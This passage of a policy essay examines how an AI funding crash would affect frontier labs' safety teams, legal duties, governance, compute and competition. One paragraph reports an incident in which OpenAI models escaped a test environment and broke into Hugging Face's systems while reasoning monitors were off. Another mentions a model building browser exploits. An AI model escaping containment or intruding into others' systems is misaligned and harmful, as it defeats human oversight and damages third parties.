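| Twitter, from November 2022 | Cut its AI ethics team and most of its safety engineers | Losing money, with about $13bn of debt from its takeover |
| Microsoft, March 2023 | Dismissed the last of its ethics and society team | Very profitable, but cutting 10,000 jobs |
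| OpenAI, May 2024 | Dissolved its Superalignment team | Raised $6.6bn five months later |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | Disbanded its AGI Readiness team | Had just raised the $6.6bn |
| xAI, 2025 | Had two or three safety staff for most of the year, according to the Washington Post | Raised $20bn in January 2026 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Disbanded its mission alignment team | Raised $122bn the following month |

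Twitter is the only one of these companies that was plainly short of money. Australia's online safety regulator found that the number of engineers working on trust and safety fell from 279 to 55 in the months after Elon Musk bought the company. That 80% cut was about the same as the cut to the whole workforce, according to Musk's own figures, so he may not have singled out safety engineers. But he also disagreed with how Twitter moderated posts, and it is hard to separate that motive from the need to save money. Moderating posts also differs a lot from testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

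In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune later reported that the team never got it. One of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 over the company's priorities, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams.

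A reorganisation like this doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of safety work. Microsoft, for example, kept its Office of Responsible AI when it dismissed its ethics and society team. But a separate team has its own budget and a leader who can object to a release, and researchers may lose both when they are scattered among product teams.

A 2026 incident at OpenAI shows that ample funding doesn't guarantee good oversight. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, recounts that OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. The monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running on those tests, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. A lab that had lost half its security and safety staff would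 probably take longer.

### Would cutting safety work save much?

Safety staff cost little compared with training. If the lab in the runway example spent $1 billion a year on safety researchers and their computing, cutting all of it would reduce annual cash burn from $22 billion to $21 billion and make the money last about one month longer.

Cutting safety research would save more if the research used a lot of computing. A fifth of the example lab's $25 billion annual spending on training compute would be $5 billion. But if the lab had stopped training and still had to pay for idle computers, safety researchers could use them at little extra cost, unless the lab rented them to someone else.

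A struggling lab may be more tempted to shorten safety testing than to cut the safety budget. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, a two-month delay for testing would cost $2 billion, twice the annual safety budget in the example. A lab with six months of cash might keep the whole safety team but give it one week instead of six to test a model. OpenAI's safety framework already allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

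Customers, courts and regulators give labs reasons to keep some safety work. Banks and hospitals won't use a model that leaks their data, so some of this work brings in revenue. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025, after parents sued over harm to teenagers. But a hospital that buys an AI system has little reason to pay for research on whether future models might escape human control. A lab could easily protect the work that customers notice and cut the rest.

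A rich buyer might support that research better than a failing lab could. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and paid for years of losses, including £477 million in 2019, while DeepMind built one of the largest AI safety groups. The promises made at the time of the sale fared worse. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board, but Google never published the names of the board's members. Google later rejected the founders' bid for more independence and, in February 2025, dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

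### Published frameworks and outside evaluators

A lab's safety framework describes which dangerous abilities the lab tests its models for and what the lab will do if it finds them. The lab can usually rewrite this framework, and a company that buys only the lab's models can use its own framework instead.

OpenAI now has two safety frameworks. It wrote the shorter one, from May 2026, to comply with California and EU rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. Only the older framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches its "critical" level of danger, and it also covers models used inside the company more fully. If OpenAI had to cut costs, it could abandon these extra commitments with less legal risk than those in the shorter framework.

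Agreements with outside evaluators are contracts, so they bind a lab more firmly than promises in a blog post. In October 2026, Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to keep hosting outside evaluators even if rivals don't.

In bankruptcy, a lab could reject these contracts like any other. The evaluator would get a claim for damages, but it might have lost little money, and the claim wouldn't restore its access. A company that bought only the models wouldn't have to give the evaluator access. But keeping an evaluator costs the lab very little, and a recent outside assessment might reassure bidders about what they were buying.

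### Duties under California and EU law

Legal duties are more likely than voluntary promises to survive a change of owner. Twitter agreed to a Federal Trade Commission order on privacy and security a few months before Musk bought the company, and the order stayed in force. The agency's chair later said that Musk had told staff to give outside writers full access to internal systems, but that long-serving security employees had limited this access to protect users' data. The order helped because the company still employed people who understood and followed it.

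California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If such a developer and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must publish and follow a safety framework. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

If a company such as Microsoft bought a whole lab, SB 53 would still apply because the lab would still be the developer. If Google bought only the models, it would have to follow its own framework, because it is a large developer too. The law might not cover an investment fund that bought the models. A bankrupt lab would remain covered, at least until its revenue for a full year fell below the threshold.

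But SB 53 mostly requires a lab to follow rules it writes itself. The lab can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount the lab in the runway example burns in less than half an hour.

The EU AI Act sets more of the rules itself. A company that offers one of the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a lab with revenue of $50 billion. A buyer that sold the model in the EU under its own name would take on these duties.

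The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with its AI law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. If Meta bought OpenAI's models, it would have to follow the law but wouldn't be bound by OpenAI's signature. A buyer that stopped selling the models in Europe would no longer have most of the law's duties.

### What state attorneys general required of OpenAI

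OpenAI has made promises to California and Delaware that other labs haven't. In October 2025 the two states' attorneys general let it turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a form Anthropic already had, while the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can demand safeguards or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. These promises matter most when cash is short, because the directors can't lawfully release an unsafe model to keep the company alive.

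The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay of a model and that the company hadn't resisted. But Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation has any staff for overseeing the company, so part-time directors may depend on OpenAI for information. If the company dismissed the employees who prepare that information, the committee would still have the power to stop a release but might not know that it should.

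The two boards also overlap almost completely. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had a year to have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, Kolter was still the only one. Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about the two delays weakens that criticism, though nobody has said publicly why the committee asked for them.

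### Would the Foundation keep control of OpenAI?

The Foundation controls OpenAI through Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. A fall in OpenAI's valuation wouldn't affect that right. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell major assets, change its mission or create most kinds of new shares that can elect directors. A rescuer that wanted to appoint directors would therefore have to persuade the Foundation.

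The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. The lab in the runway example would burn about $1.3 billion in that time. The agreement doesn't explicitly let the attorney general veto a sale, but it lets the state hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the state can take disputes to court.

None of the agreement's terms mention bankruptcy. Filing for it isn't on the list of actions that need the Foundation's approval, although the Foundation could try to replace the directors beforehand. Courts sometimes let shareholders replace directors during a bankruptcy too, but are less willing when the company is clearly insolvent and its shares are worthless.

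In bankruptcy, the court can approve a sale of OpenAI's business without a shareholder vote. The buyer would get the models but not the Class N shares, and the agreement with California applies only to those who signed it. Bankruptcy law has extra protections for charitable property, but these cover a nonprofit that goes bankrupt, not a commercial company that a nonprofit controls. California could ask the court to impose safety conditions on the sale, but the court might refuse if they lowered the price.

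If creditors took over OpenAI under a reorganisation plan, they would probably cancel the old shares, including Class N. The plan's method of choosing directors would have to be consistent with public policy as well as creditors' interests. The attorneys general could use that requirement to argue for keeping the safety committee, but I know of no court that has preserved a nonprofit's control of an AI company on that basis.

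The Foundation would also lose most of its wealth, which would affect safety work elsewhere. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, partly on making society more resilient to AI. It could protect some of that work by selling shares while they still had value.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. While still solvent, OpenAI could cite this promise to justify working with a careful rival instead of selling to the highest bidder. If it became insolvent, however, creditors would have a strong case against giving away anything valuable.

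### What would happen to Anthropic's Trust?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). It does this through a single Class T share, which carries no right to dividends or sale proceeds. Neither a lower share price nor a sale of new shares would reduce the Trust's power.

The founders keep their 50.1% of general votes only if enough of them stay. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that their special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. If most of the remaining founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Public shareholders might then decide whether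 to accept a low offer.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic would divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms if the founders' share disappeared. This would slow a buyer that wanted to replace directors.

It is less clear who could remove the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. Anthropic has since changed the Trust's terms. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found that before the IPO nobody could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one without the Trust's consent, but suspected that the unpublished trust agreement offered another way. Mowshowitz concludes from the IPO filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), employees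 have their own Class E shares, which vote on certain protections. The employees who stay through a crisis might therefore help decide whether the Trust survives it.

Before the IPO, Anthropic also had to give the Trust advance notice of any transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. The Trust doesn't run the company, but the directors it chose could vote against such a deal. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. That might help in a financial crisis, since one trustee, Ben Bernanke, led the Federal Reserve through the crash of 2008. The trustees might need outside advice to judge whether a buyer would handle the models safely.

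In bankruptcy, the Trust would have the same problem as the OpenAI Foundation. A buyer of Anthropic's assets wouldn't get the Trust's Class T stock, and a reorganisation plan could cancel it. Bankruptcy law also requires a reorganised company to ban new non-voting shares and divide voting power appropriately among its classes of shares. Creditors who had become the owners would argue that a trust with no money at stake shouldn't choose most of the board.

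Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would protect its mission only weakly. KSL reports that its directors would have to follow the public-benefit rules even if the Class T share passed to someone not committed to the mission. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce a company's public purpose, and a majority of the votes is normally enough to remove that purpose. A new owner could have both the stake needed to sue and the votes needed to remove the purpose.

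The Trust and the Foundation could achieve more by negotiating before a bankruptcy. They could refuse to support a sale unless the buyer agreed to keep a safety team, continue outside evaluations and follow a named framework for several years. If the lab then closed, it couldn't enforce those promises, so the contract would have to let another party enforce them, such as the Trust, the Foundation or an evaluator.

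## Which developers would remain at the frontier?

When a lab closes or changes hands, most of its researchers, customers and computers end up with other developers. Which developers gain depends largely on who can still afford to train new models.

### How each developer pays its bills

| Developer | Main sources of money | Position if outside funding stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers and private investors | More than $100bn in cash, but heavy losses |
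| Anthropic | Customers, stock market investors and suppliers | Positive cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, but about $900bn of commitments |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits | Could continue while Alphabet was willing to pay |
| Meta | Advertising profits | Could continue while Zuckerberg was willing to pay |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's other businesses, loans, and rent from Anthropic | Would depend on SpaceX's own income |
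| Alibaba | Profits from online shopping and cloud computing | Could continue on a smaller scale than Google |
| Zhipu | State-linked funds and other investors | Would probably need more state money |
| Mistral | Private investors and a small French state investment | Would need more state money or a richer owner |

Chinese developers have private backers as well as state support, according to Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025). DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund.

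Mistral and many of the Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If one of these developers closes, users can keep running its published models and lose only the next one. These models can be very capable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from security fixes that hadn't reached users yet.

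### Who has the computers

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of who uses the world's AI chips. It measures computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. The figures below are for the end of 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The information on who owns the chips comes from its *AI Chip Owners*.

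| Developer | Computing power, in H100 equivalents | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Probably just under 2 million | Google |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Amazon and Google |
| Meta's AI lab | Probably less than OpenAI | Meta |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | xAI itself |

Chips equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s were running worldwide, so these five developers used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and other uses, such as choosing which posts and ads people see.

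Ownership of AI computing power is much more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. If a lab that rents its computers fails, most of those computers go back to these five companies, no matter who buys the lab's models.

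OpenAI and Anthropic, the two independent labs, probably have a larger share now. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two labs to control most of the world's usable AI computing by 2028 (Wallstreetcn, *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*). He predicts that they will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips will do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation.

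That forecast assumes both labs can keep paying. If Patel is right, the failure of either lab in 2028 would free up far more computing capacity than a failure today, with fewer other large customers to take it.

### A hyperscaler absorbs the lab

If Microsoft absorbed OpenAI, the number of developers at the frontier might not change. Microsoft's own AI lab appears to be much less advanced than Google's or Meta's, so OpenAI's researchers would give Microsoft a place at the frontier that it doesn't have now. Microsoft already owns many of the chips these researchers use. It would have to decide whether to keep paying Oracle for the rest, and any capacity it gave up would go to other developers.

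If Microsoft took over OpenAI, business customers could stay with little disruption, since many already buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Anthropic might be less comfortable renting computers from the owner of its main rival, though it already rents them from Google, which also competes with it.

If Google bought OpenAI, it would remove a competitor and gain researchers and customers. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave would get their computers back unless Google took over the contracts. Microsoft could use the freed chips to build up its own lab, particularly if some of OpenAI's staff didn't want to work for Google.

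### The lab breaks up

If no single buyer takes the lab, its staff join several rivals or start new companies, and its customers choose another model, which they can do quickly. GPT-6.2 attracted 5.9% of spending on models that businesses connect to their own software, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Those customers were reacting to a disappointing model, and a lab about to switch off its service would lose customers faster.

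If a lab fails, contracts determine who gets many of the computers it used. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Broadcom guarantees most of the debt on Anthropic's leased chips and could take over the lease if Anthropic defaulted. Google has a similar right at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner data centre in New York, where it guaranteed the rent of Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic. If Anthropic failed, Google could therefore end up with buildings designed for its own chips without having to buy the lab.

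Other tenants could probably take over a single lab's computers while demand was strong. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total computing power grows at the same rate, it takes five to eight weeks to rise by 10% to 15%, which was about OpenAI's share of that total at the end of 2025.

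A breakup could also help smaller developers catch up by giving them both experienced researchers and cheap computers. This case best fits Sacks's claim that others would take a failed lab's place. But a start-up founded by former staff would need investors, so new competitors are likely only if the funding problem is limited to one lab.

### A government keeps the lab open

With state backing, the lab could keep most of its customers and computers, and rivals would gain less than if it closed. The government might also become a much larger customer. Chatham House expects US developers to pursue more defence and national security contracts after a crash, because these are a reliable source of government money.

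Some foreign customers would probably leave a lab that depended on the US government, especially if they could run an open-weight model on their own computers. Researchers who object to military work might leave too. The lab could survive, but with a different staff and a narrower business.

A rescue that covered only the existing service would leave the lab open while Google and Anthropic moved ahead.

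### Only self-funded and state-funded developers can train

If all outside funding stopped, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep operating for a while on the cash they have. But they would have to plan around not being able to raise more, so they would probably cut back on training long before their cash ran out.

Google would gain the most. About half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models. As outside customers cut back, Google could move chips to DeepMind. Meta has no cloud business, but it already rents some of its computers and could rent more as prices fell. Amazon and Microsoft would have plenty of chips but weaker labs, so they would have a strong reason to hire the independent labs' researchers.

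Even these companies would probably spend less. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year and used up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Shareholders who had just seen AI shares collapse might not let that spending continue. China's government could keep funding Chinese developers for strategic reasons, though those developers have far fewer chips.

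The frontier might then consist of Google, Meta, one or two hyperscalers with newly hired teams, and a few Chinese developers some distance behind. Anthropic would have the best chance among the independents if its customers stayed and its suppliers agreed to smaller contracts.

### How concentrated would the market become?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index can be used to compare these cases. Suppose five invented companies share the market. Two independent labs, Alder and Birch, have 35% and 30%. Cedar has 15% and two smaller companies have 10% each, and all three have profitable parents. The index is 35² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 2,550.

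If Cedar buys Birch, the index rises by 2 × 30 × 15 = 900, to 3,450. Under the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, the US authorities presume a merger is harmful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, and this merger would do both.

| Outcome | Index | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 2,550 | – |
| Cedar buys Birch and keeps every customer | 3,450 | +900 |
| Birch closes | 3,367 | +817 |
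| A government keeps Birch open, but its share falls to 20% | 2,555 | +5 |
| Alder and Birch both close | 3,469 | +919 |

The last three results assume that departing customers choose among the remaining companies in proportion to their existing shares.

If Birch closed, the market would be almost as concentrated as if Cedar bought Birch, because half of Birch's customers would go to Alder, giving it 50% of the market. Yet no company would have to report a merger. If Birch's customers instead split equally among the four survivors, the concentration index would be only 2,925. Regulators deciding whether to block a sale would therefore need a good estimate of where Birch's customers would go if it closed.

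Any market with five or fewer competitors has an index of at least 2,000, which counts as highly concentrated. In such a market, Cedar could buy a company with a share of up to about 3.3% without raising the index by more than 100 points.

The index also may not reflect important changes. If a cloud company with no model of its own bought Birch, the index would stay at 2,550, even if the buyer owned the computers that Alder rented. The government rescue also barely changes the index, however much influence the state gains over Birch.

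### Would fewer developers be safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how adding competitors can make a race to build powerful AI more dangerous. In the model, *n* teams compete, and the first to succeed wins. Each team has a capability level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

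Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

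Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But lower safety also raises the chance of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway. Each team wins one race in *n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

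Teams stop cutting safety when the benefit and the cost are equal, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Adding teams increases the danger because each team is then less likely to win and so expects to bear less of the risk it creates.

With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Teams know their own, or everyone's |
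|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |

The percentages depend entirely on the chosen values and aren't forecasts, but they show that information can add to the danger and that losing one of five teams makes only a modest difference. Reducing enmity can help more. If five teams that don't know their capabilities halve their enmity, the probability of disaster falls from 80% to 60%.

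More teams can also make the race safer if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version of the race, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Which lab fails may matter as much as how many remain. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1 and the top three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. If the second team closes, the leader raises it to 0.6. But if the second team absorbs the third and its capability rises to 0.85, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.05. The model doesn't cover mergers, but it suggests that a merger between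 two followers could make the race more dangerous.

A funding collapse could also increase enmity, because a lab that must win customers or close has more to lose than one with rich owners. With *μ* = 1 and no information, five teams with an enmity of 0.6 have a 67% chance of disaster. If one team closes but the other four's enmity rises to 0.9, the chance increases to 72%.

The model treats AI development as a single race with one winner, and it leaves out money, regulators and safety research that makes an AI system more useful. Real labs release many systems and can learn from accidents that fall short of disaster. The model is more useful for explaining why a lab might skimp on safety than for predicting whether a particular merger would make the world safer.

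The calculated risk also leaves out the danger of concentrated power, because the model counts any safe AI as a success, even if the winner uses it to dominate everyone else. At full enmity, the losing teams consider that outcome as bad as a disaster.

Competition limits what a developer can do with a powerful model. Customers can leave if it raises prices or misuses their data, and researchers can resign and do similar work elsewhere. Governments can compare what one lab says about a danger with what others have found. These checks would be much weaker with two developers than with five. A flaw in one model would also affect more people at once, because more businesses would depend on it.

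Fewer developers would be easier to supervise, and three companies could agree to delay a dangerous model more easily than ten could. But a funding collapse is a poor way to get these benefits, because the survivors would be the developers with the most cash, whether or not they were the most careful. The worst outcome would be two hyperscalers that raced each other as hard as the labs do now and also controlled the computers that any new competitor needed.

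### Would AI progress slow down?

A funding collapse would slow AI progress if progress depends mainly on growing computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines that relationship using time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a person would need. The time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

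In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used for training and on how efficiently algorithms use it. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. If both the time horizon and computing power have grown at steady rates, it follows that:

future growth in time horizon = past growth in time horizon × (future growth in computing ÷ past growth in computing)

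If computing grows half as fast, the time horizon should take 14 months to double instead of seven.

Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found roughly the relationship they expected. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

Under OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028, the formula predicts that AI able to complete a month-long task half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. OpenAI still expected to increase its spending, so a funding collapse could cause a longer delay.

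Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically provided about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. At that rate, a lab with flat spending would take about two years and eight months to double its computing power. The time horizons of OpenAI's models have grown at nearly the same rate as its computing power, so they would also take that long to double, more than four times as long as before.

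This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the model assumes that computing power, not researchers' effort, limits the search for better algorithms. It excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. That assumption is harder to defend now than in 2025, because AI does a growing share of the labs' research. Cheaper research labour could offset part of a computing shortage, though labs would still need chips to test new ideas.

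#### Chips already in use

Chips also keep working after their owners stop buying more. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the most recent year. If sales then fell by half, the world's computing power would still grow by about 30% over the next year, before subtracting any chips that wore out, compared with 150% under normal growth. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" at the end of this decade if spending merely levels off, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years and developers could still train new models with it.

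The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) warns that data centres and AI chips may become "stranded assets", investments that no longer earn back their cost. That would hurt their owners but could help a developer that still had money. In the earlier example of a cloud company, electricity and staff cost $10 million for every $100 million of rent, so the owner would be better off accepting any rent above $10 million than leaving the building idle. A surviving lab might then be able to train a model for a fraction of the previous price.

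The larger effect would come later, because developers would cancel data centres not yet under construction and chip makers would delay new factories. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that US businesses were spending 2.5% of the country's output on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the average from 2009 to 2024. If spending fell back to that average, surviving developers might have plenty of computing capacity for a year or two and then find it much harder to expand.

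Epoch AI argued in August that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. Its main evidence was nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's chips and data centres, under a plan Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The borrowing shows that a lab can finance much more computing than its current income could pay for, but mostly while suppliers such as Broadcom and Google will share the risk.

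If one lab failed, overall AI progress would probably slow little, since rivals could hire its staff and use its computers almost immediately. A collapse in funding for every developer could delay progress by years. The delay would be shorter if AI were already doing much of the research, or if Google and the Chinese government kept spending.

### Would China take the lead?

Chatham House argued in a December 2025 article that a crash could help China. American companies would raise prices and retreat to rich customers and government contracts, while Chinese developers offered cheaper open-weight models to the rest of the world. Countries that built public services around Chinese models would find it expensive to switch back. Chatham House also claimed that language models were reaching a plateau. Progress in 2026 has contradicted that, but the argument about prices doesn't depend on it.

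China has far less computing power than the United States, which would make it harder for China to lead at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a falling share. Bogaart and colleagues measure location instead of ownership, and report that about 10% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States. Even if the United States never installed another chip, China would need more than two years of 2.5-fold annual growth to catch up. The ownership estimate, at least, leaves out smuggled chips.

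Chinese developers can also rent computers abroad. After a crash, the owners of half-empty data centres would be eager for tenants, and Chinese companies might be among the few with money. The US government could restrict such rentals, and Chatham House expects it might also tighten export controls on chips. But foreign data centre owners would lose income from those restrictions while struggling to repay their lenders, so some might look for ways around them.

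China could therefore gain customers much sooner than it took the lead in training. A business that needs a cheap, reliable model may not mind that a better one exists, particularly if its American supplier has just closed.
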